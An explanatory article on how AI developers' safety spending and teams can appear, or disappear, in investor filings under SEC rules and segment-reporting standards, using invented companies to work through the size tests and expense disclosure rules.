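# Disclosure of safety work by frontier AI developers in corporate reporting

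## Which AI developers must report to investors, and what must they report?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Several of them sell shares to the public. Those that do so in the United States must file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates securities markets. The reports contain the company's accounts and describe its business and the risks it faces. Anyone can read them for free in the SEC's online database, EDGAR. Other markets, including Hong Kong, have similar requirements.

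Much of what developers publish about safety is voluntary, and they choose its form and timing. By contrast, the law sets the schedule and much of the content of investor reports, and companies face liability for false statements in them. This makes the reports a useful source of facts about who does safety work, what it costs and where it sits in the company.

Safety work means research, testing, monitoring and safeguards meant to stop AI systems causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting against their users' or makers' intentions. It includes alignment research, which studies how to train a model to pursue the goals its makers intended and how to detect when it does not. It also includes tests by staff or outside evaluators before a model's release, for instance trying to get its help with a cyberattack. After release, developers run misuse classifiers, usually smaller models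 that screen users' requests and the main model's answers and block the dangerous ones. The costs of these activities differ. Research requires salaries and compute, the computing power used to build and run models. Testing is concentrated around launches, while a classifier adds a little compute to every request it screens for as long as the product is on sale.

The definition excludes workplace safety and ordinary quality work, such as making a chatbot's tone more polite. The boundary is sometimes unclear, since a training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell. Accounting rules don't clarify the boundary because they have no category for AI safety.

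Investors and regulators want to see safety work disclosed for different reasons. To investors, it is both a cost and a protection against loss. Spending on safety lowers this year's profit, and it can also lower sales when compute is scarce. Anthropic, which makes Claude, told investors that customer demand exceeded its available compute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), so using chips to test models leaves fewer to serve customers. But safety work can also help prevent a serious incident, which could bring lawsuits, new regulation or a delayed launch.

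The SEC is concerned with whether shareholders get accurate information, and it does not judge whether a model is safe to release. A public safety regulator has to consider people who own no shares. If criminals use a model to attack a hospital, for example, the patients bear most of the harm, and the developer's share price may hardly move.

### What a listed company files

Before its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, a US company files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, which includes the prospectus for buyers. Once listed, it files an annual report on Form 10-K and a shorter Form 10-Q after each of the first three quarters of its financial year. It reports important events in between on Form 8-K. The SEC's *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, a guide for ordinary investors, goes through the annual form item by item. The only 10-K item with "safety"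 in its title is Item 4, "Mine Safety Disclosures", which covers violations at mines.

The accounts in Item 8 consist of the income statement, balance sheet, cash flow statement and statement of shareholders' equity, with notes that explain the figures. An independent accountant audits the accounts, including the notes, and gives an opinion on whether they fairly present the company's financial position. The notes matter to anyone looking for safety work because the income statement has only a few broad lines, such as "research and development", and any finer breakdown is likely to be in a note. One of the notes divides the company into business segments.

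Most of the rest of the form is narrative. Item 1 describes the business, Item 1A lists the main risks, and Item 7, "Management's Discussion and Analysis", gives the executives' explanation of the results. The auditor reads these parts for conflicts with the accounts but gives no opinion on them. If a developer wrote in Item 1 that it employed several hundred safety researchers, the auditor would not have verified that number.

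The law still applies to the narrative sections of an annual report. According to the SEC, a company may not make materially false or misleading statements or omit material information that readers need to avoid being misled, and its chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that the report is accurate and complete. The SEC does not vouch for any filing, but its staff must review each company's financial statements at least once every three years and can send comments where a disclosure looks deficient or unclear.

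The form's layout also affects what a reader learns about safeguards. According to the guide, the risk section in practice "focuses on the risks themselves, not how the company addresses those risks". A developer can therefore name catastrophic misuse as a danger without mentioning its classifiers there. Item 7 may cover what management is doing about key risks, but management largely decides how much to include.

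An accountant reviews the figures in quarterly reports by asking questions and comparing numbers, without the detailed testing of an audit. The SEC has proposed letting companies report every six months instead, and Legal 500's *What Public Companies Need To Know* (2026) still described this option as a proposal in late November. Less frequent reporting would give companies more time to reorganise or shrink a team before publishing their next full set of figures.

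### Two accounting systems

US companies must prepare their accounts under Generally Accepted Accounting Principles (US GAAP), which the Financial Accounting Standards Board writes. Most other large markets use or accept International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), which the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes. Foreign companies listed in the United States may also use IFRS as issued by the IASB.

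US GAAP and IFRS treat research and development differently, and most safety research would fall under that heading. Under US GAAP, a company generally records this spending as an expense immediately, with some exceptions for software. IFRS does the same for research, but development costs become an asset once a project meets certain conditions, including technical feasibility and probable future benefits, and the company then spreads the cost over later years. In principle, the cost of testing a nearly finished model could reduce one year's profit under US GAAP and several years' profits under IFRS.

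Both systems require a company to disclose its total research and development expense for the year, but neither requires it to divide that total by purpose. For a reader interested in safety, this is more of an obstacle than the differences between the systems, because a developer could double its spending on safety research and cut other research by the same amount without changing the published figure.

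Companies also publish adjusted figures that follow neither system. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a loss of $358.0 million and an "adjusted" loss of $293.0 million in its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*. The adjusted figure leaves out $28.2 million of pay in shares, as well as listing costs and a change in the value of certain liabilities. AI researchers often receive part of their pay in shares, so an adjusted figure can understate what a research team costs. US rules let companies publish adjusted figures if they show how these figures differ from the closest GAAP figure.

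### Materiality

Whether a company must disclose a fact depends largely on whether the fact is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The US Supreme Court set out the modern test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), which held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court applied the test to buying and selling shares. It added that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its likely magnitude for the company. The IFRS definition is similar, covering information whose omission, misstatement or obscuring could reasonably influence the decisions of investors, lenders and other creditors.

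Accountants usually start with an item's size. If a developer has revenue of $50 billion and spends $200 million a year on safety work, that spending is 0.4% of revenue, and few accountants would see a need to report it on a separate line. But SEC staff warned in a 1999 bulletin against relying on a percentage alone, because a small sum can matter for other reasons. If the same developer closed its testing team and then had to postpone its main product, investors would care far more about the closure than about the $200 million.

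Materiality is harder to judge for catastrophic risks because their probability is low and experts dispute it, while the loss could equal the company's entire value. Two honest managers could apply the probability-and-magnitude test to the same risk and reach opposite conclusions.

A company must publish material information only if a rule calls for it or if the company has made a statement that would be misleading without it. A developer that has written nothing about the size of its safety staff may therefore be free to continue leaving it out, even if some shareholders want to know.

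The materiality test may soon matter more. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, wants financial materiality to investors to be the only standard for disclosure, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026). The law firm expects some final rules in early 2027 and doubts that the changes would outlast the current administration. Under such a standard, harm that a model does to outsiders, such as the patients in the hospital example, would count only to the extent that it affects the developer's finances or an investor's decisions, for instance through a possible lawsuit.

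### Which developers are listed

As of December 2026, most of the leading US developers are listed companies or belong to one. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind and makes Gemini, has been listed for many years, as have Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. All four file 10-Ks under US GAAP. Each also has very large businesses in other fields, such as advertising, cloud computing or retail, so its AI safety staff are a tiny part of what its accounts cover.

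SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, joined them in June, having acquired Musk's AI developer, xAI, earlier in the year. It raised $75 billion in its share sale, according to Texas Public Radio's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026). The listing made public figures that xAI had been able to keep private. Its operating loss was $2.47 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up from $936 million a year earlier, as Big Technology's *Elon Musk Sold Investors The Future. Now SpaceX Has To Build It* (2026) reported from the prospectus. Musk holds more than 80% of the votes, so other shareholders who dislike what they read can sell their shares but cannot outvote him.

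Anthropic went public next. It first submitted a draft S-1 that only the SEC could see. In a short notice, it announced the submission and said that it had not yet set a price or number of shares, and that it would have the option to go public once the SEC completed its review. A company that takes this route must publish its filing before it starts marketing the shares. Anthropic's public S-1 at first left some figures blank, including third-quarter revenue and total purchase commitments, which Tom's Hardware expected an amended version to fill in before pricing. Trading began on Nasdaq on 19 November under the ticker ANT, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The first 10-Ks of Anthropic and SpaceX should follow in early 2027. Until then, their prospectuses are the main source of audited figures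 on either company.

Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and both report under IFRS. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, trades as Knowledge Atlas Technology. Its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* presents audited results under IFRS as issued by the IASB and reports research and development as a single expense of RMB 3.18 billion. The company attributed the growth in that expense to staff costs and computing service fees. MiniMax, which listed a day after Zhipu, prepared its half-year accounts under IAS 34, the IFRS standard for interim reports. Those accounts are unaudited, but Ernst & Young reviewed them.

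OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is the major exception. In the United States, a company must generally start filing regular reports when it lists on an exchange, sells shares in a registered public offering, or has more than $10 million in assets and at least 2,000 shareholders of record, or 500 who are not wealthy or professional investors. Employees who received their shares as pay do not count towards the limit, and a fund usually counts as one holder however many people have money in it. A private company can therefore grow very large without publishing accounts. Its investors and lenders may receive audited statements under private agreements.

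OpenAI announced in June that it had filed confidentially for an IPO. It added that the listing might take a while because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (The Straits Times, *ChatGPT owner OpenAI may delay IPO until 2027 on tech stock volatility*, 2026). By September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). The company now aims to list in the first half of 2027, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which draws on the *Financial Times*.

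Until OpenAI lists its shares, outsiders depend largely on what the company chooses to publish and what reporters obtain. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI IPO Timeline Slips* (2026) reports that the *Financial Times* saw audited figures showing a net loss of $39 billion in 2025, up from $5 billion the year before. Newspaper readers got the totals and a broad explanation, heavy spending on models and computing capacity, but not the full notes to the accounts, where they could have looked for smaller items.

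## How does segment reporting decide which parts of a company are shown?

The segment note divides a company into its main businesses and gives revenue, profit and some costs for each. Without it, a shareholder in a company that sells both advertising and cloud computing would see one profit figure and could not tell whether one business was covering the other's losses. For US companies, the rules are in Topic 280 of the FASB's Accounting Standards Codification (ASC 280), most of which comes from FAS 131, issued by the FASB in 1997. Companies that report under IFRS follow IFRS 8, which the IASB issued in 2006 and modelled closely on FAS 131. Both sets of rules apply to companies whose shares or debt trade publicly, or that are filing to sell them to the public.

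Under both standards, a company reports the parts that its management uses to run the business. Accountants call this the management approach. Two AI developers with the same products can therefore publish quite different segment notes if their chief executives receive different reports.

### What the management approach replaced

From 1976, US companies followed FAS 14, which required figures by industry and by geographic area. The SEC's *Segment Reporting* (1999) gives the old definition of an industry segment as a part of a company that provided a product or service, or a group of related ones, mainly to outside customers for a profit. Companies could interpret "related" very broadly. *CFO* magazine reported on an FASB study of almost 7,000 public companies, about 75% of which said they operated in only one industry between 1985 and 1991. Many probably did have only one line of business,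 so the percentage alone does not prove evasion. But the main US association of financial analysts complained in 1993 that one of the ten largest firms in the country reported all its operations as a single segment.

IAS 14, the international standard at the time, also required segments by product and by region, on the grounds that these carry different risks and returns. Companies had to measure the segments using the same accounting policies as in their group accounts.

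Analysts wanted the published segments to match the internal ones, and the FASB agreed. The IASB's *IFRS 8 Operating Segments* (2006) reprints its reasons. The FASB argued that investors who see a company "through the eyes of management" can better predict what its managers will do, and that publishing the figures costs little because they already exist. An existing internal structure is also less open to dispute than the word "industry", and using it makes the segment note consistent with the rest of the annual report, where executives had often divided up the business differently.

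The IASB took up the question as part of a joint project with the FASB to reduce the differences between their rules. Most of the research it reviewed found FAS 131 more useful to readers than FAS 14. The IASB decided that the simplest way to align the two systems was to use the text of FAS 131, and 11 of its 13 members voted for the resulting standard.

### Finding the operating segments

The procedure begins with the chief operating decision maker (CODM), the person or group that allocates resources to the parts of the company and judges their performance. The IASB's *International Financial Reporting Standard 8 Operating Segments* defines the CODM as a function, so nobody needs to hold that title. The CODM is often the chief executive or the chief operating officer but can be a committee. General Motors, one of the first companies to apply FAS 131, named its president's council, according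 to the Journal of Accountancy.

The company then identifies its operating segments. A part of the company is an operating segment if it meets three conditions:

- It carries on business from which it may earn revenue and incur expenses.
- The CODM regularly reviews its results to decide what resources to give it and to assess its performance.
- It has its own financial information.

A unit's revenue can come from elsewhere in the same company, so a data-centre unit that serves only its sister divisions can qualify as a segment. A new venture can qualify before its first sale. A corporate headquarters usually does not qualify, and neither does a department that earns no revenue or only incidental revenue.

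Some companies have one set of managers for products and another for regions, and the chief operating decision maker (CODM) reviews the results of both. In that case, US companies must use the product-based segments, while companies reporting under IFRS choose whichever set best helps readers evaluate the business.

An invented company, Calder AI, illustrates the steps. Its chief executive is the CODM and receives a monthly report on eight businesses, each with its own manager: the Calder assistant in the Americas, the assistant in the rest of the world, a platform for software developers, data centres, robotics, advertising, health, and education. All eight are operating segments. The report also covers the central research group, where Calder's safety staff work. That group sells nothing, so it is not an operating segment, even if the chief executive follows its budget closely.

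Calder may now combine segments that have similar economic characteristics, which would normally produce similar gross margins over the long term. The segments must also be similar in their products, production processes, customers, distribution methods and, where it applies, regulation. The FASB's example was a retail chain with ten stores that are essentially the same. Calder's two assistant businesses sell the same subscription to the same kind of customer and earn similar margins, so it combines them, though it could have kept them separate. Under IFRS, it would have to describe which segments it had combined and which economic indicators it had looked at.

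### The size tests

Seven segments remain. Calder must report separately any segment that reaches 10% on at least one of three measures: revenue, profit or loss, and assets. The table gives the figures in millions of dollars.

| Operating segment | Outside revenue | Internal revenue | Profit or loss | Assets | 10% tests met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant (combined) | 4,000 | 0 | 950 | 1,500 | All three |
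| Developer platform | 3,000 | 0 | 700 | 1,300 | All three |
| Data centres | 200 | 800 | 60 | 8,000 | Assets |
| Robotics | 100 | 0 | −400 | 300 | Profit or loss |
| Advertising | 950 | 0 | 140 | 400 | None |
| Health | 900 | 0 | 100 | 300 | None |
| Education | 850 | 0 | 50 | 200 | None |
| Total | 10,000 | 800 | 1,600 | 12,000 | |

The revenue test counts sales to other segments as well as sales to outsiders. The seven segments together have revenue of $10.8 billion on this basis, so a segment needs $1.08 billion to pass. The data centres, with $1 billion, fall just short, but they pass the asset test, where the threshold is $1.2 billion.

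For the profit test, Calder totals the profits of its six profitable segments ($2 billion) and the losses of the others ($400 million). The threshold is 10% of the larger total, so a segment passes with a profit or loss of at least $200 million. Robotics qualifies because of its loss, although it has hardly any revenue. If companies netted profits against losses instead, a company whose gains and losses nearly cancelled out would have a threshold near zero, and almost every segment would pass.

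Four segments have now qualified as reportable, meaning the note must show them separately. Calder then checks whether they bring in at least 75% of its revenue from outside customers. They bring in $7.3 billion of $10 billion, or 73%, so Calder must add another segment even though none of the rest passed a 10% test. Management picks which one, as the Journal of Accountancy noted when FAS 131 was new. Any of the three remaining segments would be enough, and Calder chooses education, which takes the share to 81.5%.

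Calder combines advertising and health in a category called "all other segments", with total revenue of $1.85 billion and a profit of $240 million. It has to describe where that revenue comes from, but readers cannot tell how much each business earned. Both are larger and more profitable than education, which gets its own column.

Calder can also show a segment that failed the tests. It can merge small segments to make a reportable one, but only if they have similar economic characteristics and share most of the features listed earlier. If a segment that was reportable last year falls below 10%, Calder must keep showing it as long as management considers it still significant. IFRS 8 sets no maximum number of segments, though a company with more than ten reportable segments should consider whether it has reached a practical limit. If Calder later reorganises, it must normally recast earlier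 periods to match the new structure.

Finally, Calder reconciles the segment figures with the group accounts. For revenue, it subtracts $800 million of internal sales from the $10.8 billion. For profit, it starts with $1.36 billion from the five reportable segments and adds $240 million from the others. It then deducts $20 million of profit on internal sales, $2.6 billion for central research, and $480 million for head office and interest, leaving a group loss before tax of $1.5 billion. Accountants call the research and head office amounts unallocated costs because Calder charges them to no segment. Calder has to identify and describe each material item in this reconciliation, so central research appears on its own line, with no further breakdown.

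### What a company discloses for each segment

Neither standard defines segment profit. A company reports the figure its CODM uses, even if that figure departs from the accounting policies in the group accounts, and explains how it was measured. In the FASB's illustration, the fictional Diversified Company charges its segments for pensions according to the cash it pays into the pension plan, which is not the method used in its group accounts.

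Besides profit or loss, a company gives the following amounts for each reportable segment, if they form part of the profit figure or if the CODM regularly receives them:

- revenue from outside customers and from other segments
- interest income and interest expense
- depreciation and amortisation
- unusual items under US rules, or material items of income and expense under IFRS
- the segment's share of the profits of associated companies
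- income tax
- other significant items that involve no cash.

A company also reports segment assets and spending on new long-term assets if its chief operating decision maker (CODM) receives those figures. A US company that doesn't report segment assets must explain why. IFRS 8 also requires segment liabilities if the CODM receives them.

The list of required segment disclosures does not include research and development. The FASB's 1996 draft included it, at the request of investors' representatives, but the FASB later dropped the requirement. Companies had objected that reporting research spending by segment would give competitors early insight into their plans. Others said that advertising or staff training matters more in some businesses, and many said they paid for research centrally and did not allocate it to segments. For technology companies this was a large concession, because research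 spending is one of the clearest signs of which businesses management expects to matter most in the future.

Every company must also disclose some information about the business as a whole, unless the segment note already contains it: revenue by product or service, revenue and long-term assets by country, and whether any customer provides 10% or more of revenue. The company need not name the customer.

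### The US rules since 2023

For many years, US segment notes showed a segment's revenue and profit but few of the costs in between. The FASB's *Improvements to Reportable Segment Disclosures* (2023), or ASU 2023-07, changed this for financial years beginning after 15 December 2023 and for quarterly reports from the following year.

The main addition is a requirement to disclose significant segment expenses. A company must disclose a cost if it is significant, is regularly provided to the chief operating decision maker (CODM) for that segment, and is included in segment profit. The company judges significance by the nature of the cost as well as its size. The requirement still applies if the CODM receives a ratio instead of an amount. For example, if the CODM's report shows revenue and gross margin, the cost of sales can be calculated from them, so the company must disclose it if it is significant.

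The company then subtracts the significant expenses and the segment profit from segment revenue, reports the remainder as "other segment items", and describes what they contain. In the FASB's illustration, a software segment has revenue of $12,500 and significant expenses of $2,000 for cost of revenue, $3,300 for research and development, $2,600 for payroll and $1,700 for professional services. Segment profit is $600, which leaves $2,300 of other items, including depreciation, travel and office supplies.

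The research figure in that example shows that companies may still have to disclose the item the FASB dropped in 1997. The update covers the case of a company whose CODM starts to receive research spending by segment. If the amount is significant and counts towards segment profit, the company must disclose it and normally recast earlier periods. The rule does not require disclosure if the CODM never receives the figure.

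A company that discloses no significant expenses for a segment must explain what expense information the chief operating decision maker (CODM) uses. All US companies must also give the CODM's title and position and explain how the CODM uses segment profit to assess performance and allocate resources.

ASU 2023-07 also requires companies with one reportable segment to provide the full segment disclosures. The earlier rules did not say whether they had to. These companies make up about a third of US public companies, according to academic research that the FASB cites. Deloitte's *FASB Issues Final Standard on Improvements to Reportable Segment Disclosures* reports that SEC staff addressed their choice of profit measure at a conference in December 2023. The staff said that a company managed as a single whole should normally conclude that consolidated net income is the profit measure closest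 to US GAAP. Almost every cost is deducted before net income, so such a company can leave out few costs through its choice of profit measure.

Companies with several segments have more freedom, and one of the FASB's seven members, Christine Botosan, voted against the update for this reason. She argued that a company could choose a profit measure that includes few costs, such as gross margin. Any salaries, marketing and research costs excluded from that measure would then stay out of the note, even if the CODM saw them every month. She would have required companies to disclose every segment expense that the CODM regularly receives, whatever the profit measure. If the CODM uses several measures, the company must report at least the one closest to its group accounts. This limits the choice somewhat, though management decides which measure is closest.

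Botosan also doubted that the change would produce much new disclosure. About half of the companies that FASB staff consulted early on said they would have no extra expenses to disclose. The FASB still expected nearly all companies to publish something new, partly because the "other segment items" line applies to every company.

### How IFRS 8 differs

IFRS 8 has no equivalent of the significant segment expense. It requires companies to disclose only the items on its list, which does not include staff costs, computing or research. This applies to Zhipu and MiniMax, which report under IFRS.

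A company must disclose "material items of income and expense" for each reportable segment, a requirement that is broader than some had thought. An IFRS Foundation staff paper, *Disclosure of Revenues and Expenses for Reportable Segments (IFRS 8)*, describes an understanding that the phrase meant the same as "unusual items" in the US standard. On that reading, an ordinary running cost would not qualify, whatever its size.

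The IFRS Interpretations Committee, which answers questions about how to apply the standards, rejected that narrow view in *Disclosure of Revenues and Expenses for Reportable Segments* (2024). It concluded that a company should assess whether information about an item is material to the accounts as a whole, based on the item's nature, size or both. A company must also disclose the listed items if they form part of the segment profit that the CODM reviews, even if the CODM never sees them separately. The committee did not require every line of the income statement for each segment and left the choice to the company's judgement. In *IFRIC agenda decisions* (2024), Brian O'Donovan, a committee member who leads KPMG's work on IFRS, said he expected the decision to change practice. The committee updated the text in January 2026 to refer to a newer standard on presentation, IFRS 18, without changing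 its conclusions.

The two systems can therefore treat the same cost differently. Suppose Calder's developer platform spent $900 million on computing, and the chief executive saw only the platform's revenue and total profit. Under US rules, Calder could include the $900 million in "other segment items" and mention computing in the description. Under IFRS, it would have to disclose the amount for that segment if it was material to readers of its accounts. If the chief executive instead received a detailed cost report every month, the US rules would probably lead to more disclosure. They also require companies to account for the whole gap between a segment's revenue and profit, which IFRS 8 does not.

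### Arguments over the management approach

Supporters can also argue that using internal figures makes segment reporting faster and cheaper. Under FAS 14, companies often had to create segment figures solely for publication, and quarterly reports did not include them. Using internal figures made quarterly reporting practical, which the IASB gave as a main reason for accepting segment profits that do not follow IFRS. Auditors can check the figures against management reports and board minutes. Early results were modestly encouraging. Of 14 companies that adopted FAS 131 before they had to, seven reported more segments than before, six the same number and one fewer, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

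The main objection is that readers cannot easily compare companies. If one developer charges its segments for research and another keeps the cost at group level, the second will appear to have more profitable products. The FASB accepted this drawback. It argued that the old industry segments had only looked comparable, since companies had defined them differently, and that relevance should come before comparability where the two conflict. The analysts' association had already accepted the drawback in 1993, when it wrote that if companies showed how they were really organised, analysts would do more of the work of comparing them.

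Two IASB members, Gilbert Gélard and James Leisenring, agreed that management's structure should determine the segments but voted against IFRS 8 because of how it measures them. They objected that, because the standard doesn't define segment profit, a company can leave out a cost that plainly belongs to a segment if the figure used by its chief operating decision maker leaves it out too. They wanted to keep IAS 14's definitions of revenue, expense and profit and apply them to management's own segments. The FASB had considered requiring companies to include directly attributable costs but decided against it, partly because attribution is often a matter of judgement. It also thought managers were unlikely to omit such costs from figures they rely on themselves.

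That argument depends on the published figures being the ones managers rely on, which regulators have doubted. In 2001 Robert Bayless, then chief accountant of the SEC's corporation finance division, said that too many companies had failed to show separately the parts that their CODMs regularly review. In a speech quoted by IAS Plus in *Implementation of a 'management approach' to segment definition* (2001), he found it hard to believe that these executives worked with as little detail as the notes implied. Botosan worried that companies might edit the CODM's reports to control what they have to publish, a question that researchers have also studied. Some companies and audit firms told the FASB that they expected such editing. Editing the reports leaves the chief executive with less information, but the loss may be small if the same details arrive informally.

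Companies asked for an exemption where disclosure would help competitors. Both boards refused because they thought an exemption would allow widespread non-compliance. They added that competitors usually have better sources of information than the accounts.

Most investors still prefer the management approach to the alternatives. In a 2012 survey for a review of FAS 131, about a third of investors were somewhat dissatisfied, mainly because they wanted more information about each segment. In 2018 the FASB studied two ways to make companies show more segments. One would have let companies combine segments only if they had more than ten reportable segments, and the other would have applied the size tests before any combining. The FASB dropped both after companies warned that the changes could break up natural groupings and leave a large "all other" category of unrelated businesses. Some members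 of its investor committee said their main concern was an earlier step, the choice of the level of the organisation at which a company first identifies its operating segments.

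## Can a safety team or its budget appear in the segment note?

A developer's safety team could have its own column in the segment note as an operating segment, or its cost could be a line in another segment's column as a significant segment expense. Neither US GAAP nor IFRS has a rule about AI safety, so the outcome depends on how the company organises the team and which figures reach the chief operating decision maker (CODM), who is often the chief executive.

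### The team as an operating segment

An operating segment must carry on business from which it may earn revenue, and an ordinary safety team doesn't. Its researchers study and test the company's own models, its engineers run the classifiers that protect the company's own products, and customers pay the product division. The exclusion for headquarters and departments without revenue would therefore normally apply to it. Deloitte's *Engagement in Business Activities* gives shared services and treasury departments as further examples. A safety team, like a legal department, doesn't become a business because it is essential or because the chief executive asks about it every day.

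The word "may" in the definition allows a start-up operation to be a segment before its first sale. Deloitte gives the example of a drug company's research unit that has earned nothing and possibly never will. The unit is still an operating segment because the CODM reviews its figures and management expects to recover the cost from the unit's own future revenue. Ernst & Young's guide to segment reporting (2026) agrees that a division doing only research and development might qualify in certain circumstances. Calder AI's central research group did not qualify, but another developer's research lab could if the chief executive managed it as a separate venture.

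The same case is harder to make for safety. A drug unit's discoveries become drugs, whereas an alignment team's discoveries usually improve the safety of a model that another division sells. The company might argue that customers pay more for a model they trust, but the same argument would apply to its legal and security departments. The case is stronger for a team building something it intends to sell, such as a monitoring tool for other companies' AI systems.

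A team with costs and no income must also have "operating results" for the CODM to review. Deloitte's *Operating Results Are Regularly Reviewed* interprets that term as implying at least some measure of profitability, such as gross profit. But Deloitte's guidance on research accepts that a CODM may judge a unit on its expenses alone, and a safety team would have to rely on that broader interpretation.

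The team might also earn revenue inside the company, for instance by charging the product division for each model it tests. Such a unit can be a segment if management runs the company that way. The FASB gives the example of oil and gas companies, where each stage of production may have quite different prospects. Safety testing could resemble a stage of production if every model needed a paid test before release and the chief executive judged the testers on their internal profit. If head office instead spread the team's cost across the divisions, the team would look like a shared service, which Ernst & Young says generally would not qualify as a segment.

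A safety unit has the strongest case for appearing in the segment note if it sells services to outsiders, such as testing other developers' models or licensing a classifier. According to Deloitte, a department that earns more than incidental revenue may qualify if it meets the other conditions, and US guidance lets management report a division with only incidental revenue if it thinks readers would benefit. But the segment's figures would describe a business that sells safety products. Unless the company explained how the costs were split, readers could not tell how much went on protecting its own models.

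### The budget as a segment expense

The cost of safety work has a better chance of disclosure, at least in the United States, where the 2023 rule on significant segment expenses could cover it. But that rule applies only to costs included in segment profit. If a developer with several segments keeps its safety team at head office and charges none of them for it, the rule would not require disclosure, even if the chief executive received the exact figure every month. The company would have to identify the amount in its reconciliation to group profit only if it was a significant item there. Otherwise, it could combine the amount with other corporate costs.

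A developer managed as a single segment has less room to leave out safety spending, because its profit measure will normally be net income, which includes the safety team's cost. If its chief executive regularly receives a figure for safety spending and the amount is significant, the company must disclose it, even though it has only one segment.

Some developers might charge central safety costs to their segments. Companies asked the FASB to exempt such allocated overhead, arguing that the amounts could be large without affecting how a CODM runs a segment. *Segment Reporting (Topic 280)* (2023), the full text of ASU 2023-07, explains that the FASB refused. A company must therefore assess a safety charge that the chief executive sees for each segment as it would any other cost. It must allocate the charge on a reasonable basis, but several bases may be reasonable. A developer could allocate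 the cost of its testers by revenue or by computing use, with very different results for each segment.

#### What counts as "regularly provided"

The FASB left "regularly provided" undefined. It considered specifying a frequency, but companies' responses suggested that this would also change how they interpreted "regularly reviewed", the term in the definition of an operating segment, and might change the segments themselves. SEC staff generally treat quarterly reports to the CODM as regular. Deloitte's *Segments* also reads the term as at least quarterly, but notes that the SEC has said less frequent reports could count. It is therefore unclear whether a safety figure that the chief executive sees only in the annual budget round is "regularly provided".

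The FASB also chose "provided" over "reviewed" for this rule. Some companies had pointed out that a CODM receives a lot of information and uses only part of it, but the FASB kept the broader term because the narrower one might have led to less disclosure. A company therefore cannot omit a safety expense line just because its CODM does not read it.

The format of the information makes little difference, so dashboards and ratios count as well as paper reports. If the chief executive learns each quarter that safety takes 8% of a $5 billion research budget, the company can easily compute safety spending of $400 million. A report that safety uses 8% of the lab's chips is a less clear case, because it leaves out salaries and the chief executive may not know what a chip-hour costs. The FASB acknowledged that "easily" is partly subjective.

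Under FASB guidance, a company might disclose no significant expenses for a segment if, for example, its CODM regularly receives only budgeted or forecast costs. This implies that a planned safety budget need not appear in the note if the CODM never receives the actual spending. The rule also covers only information given to the CODM, who may not be the chief executive. Deloitte describes a sports equipment maker whose chief operating officer allocates resources between the product units while the chief executive sees only company-wide results. The chief operating officer would probably be the CODM there, alone or with the chief executive. If an AI developer worked this way and its chief operating officer alone was the CODM, a monthly report on safety costs to the chief executive or a board committee would not be enough to require disclosure.

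#### What counts as "significant"

The FASB did not define "significant" either, but it said an expense is significant if leaving it out would change a reader's understanding of the segment enough to change their investment decision about the whole company. The same amount might not be significant if it were missing from the group accounts.

Deloitte says that no fixed percentage determines which expenses a company must disclose, and that a company may disclose one expense and omit another of similar size after weighing other factors. It adds that larger expenses are harder to justify omitting. The other factors could favor disclosing safety spending. A developer might spend little on pre-release testing, but if a failed test can delay its main product, investors have reason to care about a cut in that budget. A company could reply that investors would care about the delay, which it can explain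 elsewhere, and not about the testing budget. The official text doesn't settle this disagreement.

Disclosure also depends on how a company divides its costs. Some companies wanted permission to combine the CODM's expense lines into broader groups before judging significance. The FASB declined, partly because this would depart from the management approach. Its decision makes it harder to combine a large safety line with other "research and development" costs. However, if the chief executive receives separate lines for alignment research, testing and classifiers, the company may judge each of these smaller amounts insignificant.

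### How a safety figure can disappear

Brackwater, another invented developer, has three parts. Products has revenue of $10 billion and a profit of $4 billion. Research costs $5 billion and Safety costs $600 million, and neither has any revenue. The chief executive reviews all three every month, and Brackwater treats each as an operating segment, although counting Safety as one is a generous reading of the rules.

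The two loss-making segments lose $5.6 billion between them, more than Products earns, so the threshold for the profit-or-loss test is $560 million. Safety passes and gets its own column. If it cost $500 million, the combined losses would be $5.5 billion, the threshold would be $550 million, and Safety would fail. It would also fail the revenue and asset tests, since it has no revenue and, we assume, few assets. The 75% rule wouldn't require the company to report Safety separately either, because Products already brings in all the outside revenue.

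Brackwater would then put Safety under "all other segments". If Safety were the only unit there, its $500 million would still be visible, though not necessarily under its own name. Combining it with one or two other small units would be enough to hide the figure. Brackwater could choose to report Safety in its own column if management thought the information useful.

The cut-off is one-ninth of Research's costs, or about $556 million, so it rises as Research grows. If Research spent $6 billion, the cut-off would be about $667 million, and Safety would fall below it even if Brackwater raised safety spending from $600 million to $650 million. Brackwater would then have to keep reporting Safety separately only if management judged the segment to be of continuing significance.

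If Safety charged Products for its work, it would be even less likely to get its own column. Billing its full $600 million cost would give it a better claim to be an operating segment, but it would no longer make a loss. It would have to meet the revenue test instead, which counts internal sales, and that would require billing about $1.1 billion.

If Safety again costs $600 million and Brackwater moves it into Research, the note has two columns, Products with a profit of $4 billion and Research with a loss of $5.6 billion. Safety's people and spending do not change.

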